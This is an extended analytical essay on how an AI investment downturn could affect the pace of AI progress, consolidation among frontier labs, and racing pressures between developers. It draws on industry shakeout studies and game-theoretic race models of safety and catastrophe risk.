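That calculation is optimistic because it treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and some ideas only help in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which efficiency improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for frontier models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. If models stopped getting bigger, some of the measured efficiency gains would disappear too.

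In a downturn, the price of existing capabilities might fall as fast as ever while the best models improved slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of achieving a given score on difficult tests has fallen five- to tenfold a year, but much of the improvement in the best scores came from models that cost more to run.

A shortage could still make researchers more careful with compute, since they have little reason to choose experiments well when they can run any they like. A lab that had to cut its experiments by a third would presumably drop the least promising ones first, and so lose less than a third of its progress. No frontier lab has yet had to make such cuts for long, so it is unknown how much less.

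### Customers, investors and research

A lab can also move compute between customers and research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a lab that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. He assumes that a lab needs four times as much research compute to double its pace. Even if this lab moved all its customers' compute to capability research, it would have 1.9 times as much for that research and would progress only about 38% faster. It could make this change only once, and it would lose all its revenue. Gan chose these numbers for a hypothetical scenario and did not measure them.

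A lab that needs cash is more likely to shift resources from research to products than the reverse. In a 2025 online debate, one writer argued that a bear market would lead investors to demand profits, and that labs would then move people and money into products such as customer-service software. The writer thought impatient investors would be especially unwilling to pay for an AI that could do AI research, because it would earn almost nothing until it led to something far more powerful.

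Critics replied that OpenAI's investors had little power over Altman, who had outlasted the board that tried to remove him. One agreed that OpenAI could become more profitable mainly by cutting research, but doubted that a company committed to its own data centres could change direction quickly. Another pointed out that Google had just caught up with OpenAI, so a profitable company could do frontier research as well as one funded by investors. If the independent labs failed, the research could continue inside the big technology companies or with government support.

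Events since then have weakened the writer's argument about products. Many customers turned out to want coding agents most, which write and test software with little supervision. Demand for these agents helped raise Anthropic's annualized revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The agents also help the labs' own researchers, so a lab that concentrates on its best-selling product may also be speeding up its research.

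Commercial pressure can still take people away from other work. Late in 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT, even if that delayed other projects. He was responding to competitors, but pressure from investors could have the same effect. By late 2026 investors had not forced OpenAI to economise. It was on course to burn $45 billion of cash that year and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

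### If AI does the research

The delays estimated above could all be too long if AI systems take over much of AI research. Better models could then find better algorithms, which would produce still better models, even if nobody bought more chips. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the compute available for experiments limits progress. Under that assumption, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have no more compute to test their ideas on than human researchers do.

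Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill, examine the possibility directly. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI can keep up without any growth in human labour or training compute. Whether it happens depends on three quantities multiplied together:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
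- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

If the product is above one, each round of improvement leads to a proportionally larger one and progress accelerates, while below one the rounds get smaller.

The paper estimates that the product reaches one when a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much coding agents help engineers, it puts the actual increase in productivity at about 9%, which makes the product roughly 0.6. The paper calls this a rough calculation and suggests that the figure has been rising.

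At 0.6, AI research tools multiply progress but can't sustain it on their own. Suppose extra experiments improve algorithms by 10%. The resulting better models would add about 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%, but the extra experiments would still be needed for the first 10%. If compute and staff stopped growing, progress would continue for longer than it would without AI's help, then gradually fade. If both grew at half their old rate, progress would eventually slow by about half, as in the simpler model, but the slowdown would take longer.

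Above the threshold, growth in compute would matter much less. A downturn after that point might hardly slow AI, because progress could keep accelerating on the chips the labs already had. A downturn before it would delay AI in reaching the threshold, perhaps by about ten months, as in the example of flat spending.

A shortage of chips could also keep the product below one. Suppose a lab can run 1,000 experiments a month and acquires ten times as many artificial researchers. The lab would still be limited to 1,000 experiments, but the researchers could choose better ones, find mistakes before a run starts and stop failures early, which might double what the lab learns from each experiment. Further gains would be harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that attempts to measure how well research labour can replace experimental compute have so far been inconclusive.

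AI agents that do research also need chips. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about once a month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the stock of compute were fixed, that growth couldn't continue for long without taking chips from experiments or customers. More efficient software and hardware help for now. The number of agents that the world's chips could run grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

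Progress also depends on a slower loop through the labs' finances. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better models. A lab whose sales kept growing through a downturn could buy some of the compute that investors no longer wanted to fund. If the downturn cut sales too, the lab would have to rely on better algorithms while having less money for the experiments that produce them.

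## Does a downturn leave fewer labs at the frontier?

Few labs could stay at the frontier through better algorithms alone if their rivals still had money for experiments. A downturn lasting several years would therefore probably remove at least one frontier lab. It would also leave fewer startups with funding and give a few owners more of the world's compute. But the number of frontier labs could also fall during a boom, because each generation of models costs much more than the last, so it is hard to tell how many departures a downturn has caused.

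### Why growing industries lose companies

A shakeout is a period in which many firms leave an industry while its output continues to grow. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) studies four sharp shakeouts in the United States, in cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. The number of US car manufacturers fell from 272 in 1909 to 9 in 1941 (Klepper, 2001, *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*). After 1930, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made more than 80% of the industry's cars.

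In Klepper's explanation, larger companies can afford more research because they apply each improvement to more products. An idea that saves $10 on every car is worth $1 million a year to a company that makes 100,000 cars but only $10,000 to one that makes 1,000. In Klepper's model, rivals copy each improvement after one period, and prices fall along with everyone's costs. Small companies do too little research of their own to keep up, and new ones stop entering because they would have to start small. When each weak company closes depends on luck. It closes for good if bad luck, such as an unexpected shortage of capital, pushes its costs above the market price for even one period.

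*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) puts more weight on single inventions that favour large producers and force out companies that fail to adopt them. It traces the closure of many American tyre makers in the 1920s to the Banbury mixer, invented in 1916, and finds that car sales don't appear to explain the closures.

The effect of recessions on these shakeouts is unclear. In 1921, 30% of tyre makers closed. The year began in a severe recession, which may have closed companies that the new technology had already weakened. Yet the number of carmakers fell steadily from 1909 to 1941 except between 1919 and 1921, a period that included the same recession.

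*Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006) presents a theory in which a shortage of money matters more. A company can run old equipment cheaply because it has already paid for it. When the equipment needs replacing, the company may be unable to finance the new generation, or may decide that this is a good time to leave the industry. Planes averaged 17 years old at American airlines that closed and 10.4 years at those that survived, though an airline failing for other reasons would also put off buying planes.

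The theory predicts earlier shakeouts where technology improves faster. Under the paper's equation, owners would replace equipment after about 9.6 years if new equipment improves by 10% a year, and after about 4.7 years if it improves by 30%, assuming an interest rate of 10% and yearly upkeep at 20% of the purchase price. A frontier lab has to decide whether to replace its model even more often, because rivals can overtake it within months. In a two-year downturn, each lab would probably have to choose at least once between financing a new generation and giving up.

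*The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) applies shakeout theory to 155 digital and AI industries and finds that the number of companies in almost all of them has peaked only recently. In the median industry, a company at the 90th percentile of size has about 40 times as many employees as one at the 10th. For carmakers at their peak, the ratio was 33, measured in cars sold. In the paper's model, a wider gap leads to a more abrupt shakeout. But the data sort companies into only five size bands and cover venture-backed companies in general, so they are better evidence about AI startups than about frontier labs.

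### The cost of staying at the frontier

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that AI faces similar pressures. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, and one model can write software, plan holidays and give health advice. As that fixed cost grows, a market of a given size can support fewer labs.

Suppose the labs together earn $60 billion a year from customers after paying the cost of serving them, and each lab must spend $10 billion a year on research and training to stay at the frontier. That income can support six labs. If investors contribute another $40 billion a year, ten can survive, but four of them depend on that investment continuing. If the spending required of each lab later triples while the income from customers doubles, that income can support only four labs.

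The cost of staying at the frontier also depends on what rivals spend. If a downturn made every lab in this example spend $7.5 billion instead of $10 billion, customers could support eight labs. A downturn is more likely to reduce the number of labs if it affects them unequally, for example if Google can keep spending while a lab that depends on investors can't.

A lab that falls behind is at a disadvantage when it tries to catch up. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, and labs use that compute to recruit them. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop in which the lab with the best internal model uses it to develop its next model faster. This effect was modest in 2024 but is stronger now that coding agents do much of the labs' programming.

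Labs have caught up before, though. Google was slow to see how important chatbots would become, yet by November 2024 it had the second-best model in a ranking based on users' preferences. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place in the same ranking only 17 months after he founded it. Sixteen labs had by then overtaken the original GPT-4, which had led the field a year earlier. (Overtaking it was not the same as reaching the frontier, since users would have preferred the best model of the time to the original GPT-4 in about 71% of comparisons.)

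Google and xAI both had someone willing to pay for their attempts to catch up. A lab that missed a generation of models because it ran out of money would first have to persuade investors to fund a company that was already behind.

### Labs that gave up during the boom

Inflection, one of the three labs whose funding rose sharply in 2023, stopped competing to build frontier models nine months after raising $1.3 billion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that year, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.AI. These deals left the startups formally independent, at a time when competition authorities were making large technology companies wary of buying AI companies outright. The authorities still looked into the Inflection deal as a possible disguised takeover.

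A general shortage of money can't explain the three deals, because investment in AI was booming. Korinek and Vipra think the startups had realised how few developers the market could support as costs rose. This explanation fits Inflection, which had raised a large sum but would have needed far more for its next models. It is less clear whether it fits Adept and Character.AI, and Korinek and Vipra offer little evidence about any of the three companies' finances.

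Lack of money doesn't obviously explain the later purchases either. When SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026, xAI needed enormous sums but could still find them, and was raising one of the five largest venture rounds of the quarter. SpaceX later bought Cursor, which makes coding tools, apparently to help xAI catch up. Sellers were in a strong position in those months. Lessin reports in *Why Big Tech is Suddenly Paying Up for Startups* that bankers were talking about a record nine suitors for OpenRouter, a company that helps customers switch between AI models.

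By 11 October 2026, Nvidia was reportedly in early talks to buy Reflection AI, hire its staff or invest more in it (Riley, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*). The Nasdaq had peaked only five days earlier, so the sell-off is unlikely to have started those talks. It is more likely to have led to Amazon's deal in late November to hire staff from the startup Decart, but similar deals were common before share prices fell.

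Rising costs can reduce the number of labs and startups even when money is plentiful. In a downturn, more companies would be for sale at lower prices, but a company like OpenRouter would attract fewer than nine bidders.

### Cheap chips, free models and experienced staff

A downturn could also help new labs, as the dot-com crash may have helped Google. If AI companies had built too many data centres, compute would become cheaper, as long-distance bandwidth did after the telecom bust. A new lab could then train a model for much less than the established labs had paid.

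By late November 2026, the sell-off had made compute harder for startups to obtain. Neoclouds were asking for deposits because their own lenders had become nervous. In Newcomer's *VC Funding Keeps Flowing*, companies that run AI models for other businesses said neoclouds now wanted as much as 50% of a contract's value in advance, whereas until recently they had often asked for nothing. A startup that signed a $200 million contract might therefore have to pay $100 million before it could use any chips.

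Compute prices would probably fall later, if labs cancelled orders or bankrupt neoclouds sold their chips. But the cheapest compute might go to buyers who could pay at once, and established companies are more likely than startups to have the cash.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it cheaper to stay near the frontier. A startup can adapt one instead of training its own, so it could still offer a good product in a downturn. But somebody has to pay for the original training. Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising. Nvidia has funded several other developers of open-weight models, and when its chief executive resigned in November, one investor worried that this funding could fall to zero. If these companies cut their spending, the free models would gradually fall further behind the best proprietary models.

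Staff from a failed lab could also start new ones. In Klepper's account of the car industry, the most successful companies produced the most spin-offs and the best ones. Anthropic's founders likewise came from OpenAI. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for a new company, Discovery Loop, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Investors were therefore still willing to back famous researchers during the sell-off. But the money is far less than a frontier lab needs, since it would pay for only about two training runs of the current size, without any experiments or salaries.

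### Who could buy a failing lab?

The effect of a lab's failure depends on who gets its customers, staff and compute. Suppose five labs have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the market, and the largest one fails. If its customers divide evenly among the other four, the new leader has 32.5%. If the second-largest lab takes over the whole business, that lab has 55%. Four labs remain in both cases, but the market is far more concentrated in the second.

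OpenAI may be the leading lab most exposed to a long funding contraction, because it depends heavily on outside money and has had more trouble raising it than Anthropic. Hardly anyone could buy OpenAI at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking in November, but a 90% fall would reduce that to $125 billion. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% in the dot-com crash. Microsoft already owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so buying the rest at the lower valuation would cost it about $94 billion, roughly half the cash Microsoft's business produced in its latest financial year.

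The buyer of a whole company takes on its debts and contracts, and OpenAI has secured about $750 billion of compute. A cautious buyer might prefer to hire the researchers and license the models, as Microsoft did with Inflection. The contracts would then stay with the rest of OpenAI. Oracle and the other companies that had built data centres for OpenAI would lose most of their expected rent.

Few other companies could afford even this. Anthropic has roughly $250 billion from its cash reserves and share sale, but it has promised to spend more than three times as much on compute. Alphabet and Amazon could free up cash by building fewer data centres. Nvidia has reason to keep its customers in business, but it could have to support several at once while its own sales were falling. SoftBank might once have put up much of the money, but it has lost too much market value to be a likely rescuer.

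Most plausible buyers of a struggling lab already own large amounts of compute or control its supply. A crash would therefore probably turn an independent lab into part of a larger technology company. Competition authorities could object, but they would have less reason to block a sale if the lab would otherwise close.

### Government support

Governments could keep a lab independent, most simply by buying its services. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American AI companies will seek more defence and national security work if consumer markets prove disappointing. The Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

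Such contracts would have to be much larger to rescue a frontier lab. The Pentagon signed an estimated $53 billion of contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, according to a later Chatham House paper. That is about $11 billion a year, or a fifth of the outside money that OpenAI alone expects to need each year until 2030. Contracts also depend on politics. In 2026, a dispute with the White House over how the government could use Anthropic's models put the company's military work in doubt.

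A loan guarantee would have more effect per dollar spent. The government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't, so they accept a lower interest rate. At the government's own borrowing rate of about 5%, a $5 billion loan would cost CoreWeave $250 million a year in interest, instead of $900 million at the November yield on its bonds. Taxpayers would bear the loss if the borrower failed.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might "backstop" loans for AI infrastructure. She withdrew the remark after strong criticism, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed,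 others would take its place.

Sacks's argument would weaken with every lab that failed. A government can easily let a lab fail when four remain, but it would find this much harder if only two remained and it relied on both for defence. A rescue is therefore more likely late in a shakeout than at the start.

The government could also buy shares in a lab, as it did with the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10%. Owning part of one lab would give officials a financial reason to favor it over its rivals. Aid offered to every lab on the same terms would create less favoritism, but established labs would still find it easier to use than startups would.

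Beraja and Buera study a different kind of support, government subsidies for small companies. They find that when companies mainly compete to become the one that dominates a market, the government can usually wait and subsidise small companies only if the industry becomes too concentrated. This advice assumes that new companies can still enter at that stage. Given the cost of frontier models, such a subsidy might have to reach tens of billions of dollars a year.

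### Would China gain?

Chatham House argues that a bust in the United States would help Chinese developers. American companies would raise prices and retreat to rich customers and government contracts. Chinese companies, funded by the state as well as private investors, would sell cheap open-weight models to everyone else, especially in poorer countries. Customers who had built their systems around Chinese models would find it expensive to switch.

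One premise of this argument, that language models had stopped improving much, no longer fits the evidence. The top score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities kept rising in 2026 at about the same rate as before. If models did stop improving, Chinese labs would have an obvious opportunity to catch up. They would have less opportunity in a bust caused by too much borrowing, since the best-funded American labs could keep advancing.

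The sell-off has also hurt Chinese companies, wiping $1.7 trillion off the value of Chinese technology shares by late November, according to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). Shares in Z.AI, one of the first language model developers to list in Hong Kong, had fallen more than 85% from their June peak, and its rival MiniMax was trading below its IPO price. Chinese regulators had reportedly given banks informal instructions about pausing new listings. State support evidently hasn't protected these companies from the sell-off.

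The strongest Chinese labs could still raise money. Moonshot AI closed a private round at a valuation of about $50 billion and planned to raise up to $5 billion in Hong Kong in early 2027. In October DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan (about $12 billion), up from an original target of 50 billion yuan. These are large sums for labs known for working cheaply, but DeepSeek's $12 billion would pay for less than four months of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX.

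Chinese developers therefore seem more likely to gain users in a bust than to take the lead. The later Chatham House paper suggests that defence spending and countries' desire for their own AI, together with a valuation bubble, could open the race to other countries too. But the amounts are still small. One of Europe's newest defence-technology funds has allocated $500 million, about the compute cost of a single frontier training run.

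### Startups, labs and owners of compute

Startup funding is already becoming more concentrated in some places. Indian AI startups completed 93 funding rounds in 2026 up to late November, compared with 165 in all of 2025, but raised 64% more in total, $1.84 billion, according to The New Indian Express' *Indian AI startups face valuation scrutiny as global tech stocks slide* (2026). The average round nearly tripled, from $6.8 million to $19.8 million. The sell-off can't be the main cause, because the number of rounds had been falling all year, but it gives investors another reason to fund only the companies they trust most.

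In the United States, private investors had barely cut back by late November. Sierra raised more than $1 billion, and Cognition was reportedly discussing a valuation of $75 billion. One founder told Newcomer that venture firms change their behaviour only about nine months into a downturn, when they start to doubt they can raise their next fund. On that estimate, the worst period for startups would begin around July 2027 if share prices stayed low. Many startups would close or be sold, but thousands would remain, so customers would still have many AI products to choose from.

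Frontier labs are better protected from a short downturn. OpenAI expects its existing money to last until 2028, Anthropic has just completed a record share sale, and Google DeepMind and xAI have large owners. A slump that ended in 2027 would probably not eliminate any of them unless revenue also collapsed. One that lasted into 2029 could easily end OpenAI's independence, and SpaceX might become unwilling to keep funding xAI.

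Ownership of compute is likely to become more concentrated in a downturn, even if every frontier lab survives. Neoclouds have to keep borrowing to replace their chips, and some would run out of lenders. Investment funds might buy a few of their data centres, but the funds would soon need billions of dollars for new chips, which hyperscalers are better able to pay for. Labs would then have fewer independent companies to rent from, and more labs would depend on the owner of a rival, as Anthropic already does by renting from Google and SpaceX.

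## Does a downturn weaken the race to deploy?

Frontier labs might be more careful if there were fewer of them. Racing pressure is the incentive to train or release sooner, with less safety work, because a rival may get ahead. In a downturn, the weaker labs lose money first, so some leave and others fall further behind. This gives the leader extra time, some of which it can use for testing. Mathematical models of AI races partly support this argument, but much of the benefit can disappear if the downturn also makes coming second far worse.

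### The leader's margin

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner can cause a disaster. Its AI does so with probability 1 − s and works with probability s.

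A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a lead of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. The leader can raise its safety until the second team is indifferent between these options:

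s − Δ = s(1 − e)

This gives s = Δ/e. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and its lead divided by enmity, which matches the paper's result.

With enmity of 0.6 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is about 0.17, so it has an 83% chance of causing a disaster. If the second team runs out of money and the next team is 0.3 behind the leader, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of a disaster falls to 50%.

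But the downturn may also raise enmity. In a boom, a lab that comes second can usually raise more money and try again, while in a slump it may go bankrupt. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss bankruptcy, but it seems reasonable to interpret it as raising enmity in their model, because it widens the difference between winning and losing, which is what enmity measures. If enmity rises to 0.9, safety at the wider lead is only 0.33. The leader is still more careful than it was at the start, but half of the improvement is lost.

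The leader becomes safer only if its lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. If enmity rises by 50%, from 0.6 to 0.9, and the lead grows by only 40%, from 0.1 to 0.14, the leader becomes slightly less safe.

The paper assumes that every team has the same enmity, but only the second team's enmity affects the calculation. A rich leader therefore can't ignore a close rival's money troubles. Google could expect years of profits and still feel pressure to hurry because the second-place lab would fail unless it won the race.

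Shared ownership reduces enmity, which is how much one developer loses if another wins the race. Google holds shares in Anthropic, so it would lose less if Anthropic won than if OpenAI did. Armstrong and colleagues suggest mergers and joint projects as ways to reduce enmity, and a downturn may bring more of both.

### The number of teams and what they know

In this model, more teams usually mean a higher chance of disaster. The table shows that chance, calculated with the paper's formulas for teams with enmity of 0.6 and capabilities that vary at random between 0 and 1. The figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts for real labs.

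| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 3 | 44% | 66% | 59% |
| 4 | 58% | 71% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 75% | 72% |

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of a disaster from 72% to 67%, because the top two teams tend to be further apart when there are fewer teams. In any particular race, though, the lead would not change if the lab in fourth or fifth place left. A downturn can make the leader more careful only if it removes or slows the leader's closest rival.

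As an exception, having more teams makes a disaster less likely when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. If capabilities vary between 0 and 5, the chance of a disaster is 3.4% with two teams and 2.4% with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Once a team knows that a rival is close behind, it has a strong reason to cut corners. Frontier labs know a good deal about each other's released models and much less about unreleased ones, so their situation falls between the last two columns.

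Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) are more optimistic about openness in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model of countries racing for a dangerous military technology, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. Overall, public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge except in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. A downturn could make the AI race more decisive. If investors will fund only one or two labs, a slightly better model may determine which labs get the money.

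### What second place is worth

In the Armstrong model, a team can gain speed only by giving up safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) instead lets labs choose how fast to develop. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that moves faster reaches each dangerous stage knowing less. In his main example, three racing labs have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. He takes that figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate of the real risk. With two labs, the chance falls to 53%.

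Each lab in the model has some value that it keeps whoever wins, provided there is no catastrophe. The winner also gets a prize, which in the main example is three times that value. Gan's results for larger and smaller prizes can therefore represent two kinds of downturn:

- If the prize shrinks by two-thirds, labs cut the share of their compute that goes to capability research from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of a catastrophe falls to 49%.
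- If the value that every lab keeps shrinks by two-thirds while the prize stays the same, they raise that share to 95%, and the chance rises to 81%.

A smaller market for AI weakens the race only if the difference between winning and losing shrinks relative to what a loser keeps. If both shrink by the same proportion, the labs race as hard as before.

The cause of the downturn affects which of these happens. A technical disappointment would mainly shrink the prize, because labs would expect even the winner to earn less than they had hoped. A financial bust might leave long-term hopes for AI intact but bankrupt the labs that come second, which mainly shrinks what losers keep.

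In the main example of Gan's model, being a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against it by 2.5. If the race were more decisive, so that a year's lead multiplied the odds by about six, the model's labs would again put 95% of their compute into research.

Expensive capital could add to the pressure by making labs less patient. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies whether two firms might slow down without a government forcing them to. In the model, restraint is easier to sustain when firms discount future profits less, because a disaster would end those profits for both firms.

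At a discount rate of 5%, $1 billion of profit ten years from now is worth about $614 million today. At 18%, roughly the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in November 2026, it is worth only $191 million. A lab that had to pay such rates would have much less reason to protect its long-term profits. But central banks often cut interest rates in a recession, so a safe borrower such as Alphabet might become more patient at the same time.

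### When the follower gambles

A wide lead is less reassuring if a trailing lab can still cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries racing to use a risky military technology. Each country can use the technology now or wait to understand it better. Unlike in the Armstrong model, the trailing country has some chance of winning, and its attempt can cause a disaster that harms both.

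This simplified example uses the values from the Armstrong model, with labs instead of countries. Suppose a lab will certainly lose if it waits. If it rushes out a model, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 40% chance of causing a disaster and a 40% chance of losing anyway. Waiting is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, and rushing is worth 0.2 + 0.4(1 − e). At enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth 0.40 and rushing is worth 0.36, so the lab waits. At 0.9, waiting is worth 0.10 and rushing is worth 0.24, so the lab rushes.

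If the same lab were level with the leader, it might hope to win with a model it understood better, and have less reason to gamble. Stafford and colleagues find that a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the follower's existing technology gives it a decent chance of winning. The leader may then also hurry to finish before the follower causes a disaster. A tie is more dangerous when enmity is lower or the follower is too weak to win even by cutting corners.

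How well this describes AI labs depends on how much harm a lab in second or third place could do. If only the world's most capable AI system can cause a catastrophe, the Armstrong model is the better guide. But leading AI systems already have dangerous abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A lab a few months behind could plausibly do serious damage with a similar model.

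Some experimental evidence also suggests that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. People in a game have far less at stake than a company's directors do, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size at a real lab.

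Even a lab with no rivals would take some risks. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that a monopolist keeps advancing until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra danger to its own business. It may well stop later than the public would like, because it ignores harm to everyone else.

In the same model, two firms that can immediately see when the other stops don't go beyond a certain limit, which in several versions is close to where a monopolist would stop. But if the firms are slow to learn that the other has stopped, or don't trust each other much, they may race until a disaster happens. Good monitoring could therefore matter more than whether one more lab leaves.

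A downturn does less to ease the race to deploy than trust between labs would. A lab that slows because it is short of money hasn't promised to stay slow, and its rivals will expect it to speed up again when investors return. They may also find it hard to tell how much it has slowed, since it can keep training models without releasing them.

### Which labs slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. They said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", as Axios reported. A downturn that slowed every lab equally would avoid this problem without any agreement. But it wouldn't change the leader's margin over its closest rival, so under the Armstrong model labs would take no more care unless enmity changed too.

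Gan's model gives more reason for hope about a shared slowdown, because labs gain time for safety research. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a common rule that lengthened this period by 12 months would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 47%. A downturn would probably achieve less, because safety researchers would have fewer chips when money was short. The model leaves this out, since safety knowledge in it grows with time and with the share of compute that labs give to safety, not the total amount.

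Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine what happens if compute becomes more expensive for everyone. Each lab divides its compute between safety (Xₛ) and performance (Xₚ). A lab's odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to:

Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

Here α and β measure how much safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. For identical labs, more expensive compute improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

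Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a lab halves both kinds of compute. If θ is 1.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 19%, because its system is now weaker and much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by about 16%, because the lost safety work outweighs that benefit. The right value of θ for frontier AI is uncertain. Labs in this model also can't go bankrupt, so it covers only some of the effects of a downturn.

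A downturn might instead slow only the followers, for example if investors stopped funding the labs that depend on them while Google kept spending. The Armstrong model predicts that the leader would then be more careful, provided enmity doesn't rise too much. Jensen and colleagues find that if one lab gets a large enough advantage in the price of compute, the chance of a disaster can fall almost to zero. But a small advantage can increase the danger, because the favoured lab may use its cheaper compute to improve performance while its rivals are still close enough to compete.

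These results suggest that the danger could rise before it falls. Early in a slump, the followers would still have capable models and some cash, but their chances of winning would be getting worse. They would stop being a threat only once they had fallen too far behind or closed. A downturn that ended before then could leave the industry with desperate labs whose exit might have eased the race.

If the downturn slows the leader instead, its rivals catch up. This could happen if the leading lab depended on investors and a close follower had a profitable parent company. In the earlier example, shrinking the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 at an enmity of 0.6 would cut safety from 0.5 to 0.17. Jensen and colleagues also find that bringing labs closer together can make them cut corners, at least when better performance makes safety much harder. Stafford and colleagues would expect safety to improve only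 if the follower had been desperate enough to gamble.

Gan's results suggest that slowing any one lab helps somewhat, because every fast lab adds to the danger. If one of the three labs in his model nearly stops capability research, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit on all three labs would achieve. However, the labs in his model start level, so this result leaves out the harm from a lab losing a comfortable lead.

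A downturn could also slow only one country. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A bust confined to the United States would impose the one-sided slowdown he rejected. If American labs lost their lead over Chinese ones, they would have less room for caution, and governments may be more hostile to each other than companies are. The 2026 sell-off doesn't fit this case well because it has also hurt Chinese developers.

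In Stafford and colleagues' model, other countries could make the race safer by helping a desperate follower catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead, but the researchers caution against treating this as general advice. Reducing hostility between the rivals may be a better policy, since it never increases the danger in the model.

### Pressure to train and pressure to sell

These models mostly describe pressure to develop a better AI before a rival does. Gan leaves customers' payments out of the labs' payoffs. A lab short of cash also faces pressure to sell what it already has, and a downturn can strengthen this pressure while weakening the pressure to train a better AI.

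*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines where a lab gets the chips for more safety research. As in Gan's earlier example, customers get 45% of the compute and safety gets 5%. If the extra chips come from the customers' share, new capabilities arrive on schedule, but if they come from capability research, progress slows. A lab that needed revenue would presumably protect its customers' share, so more safety work would slow its capability research.

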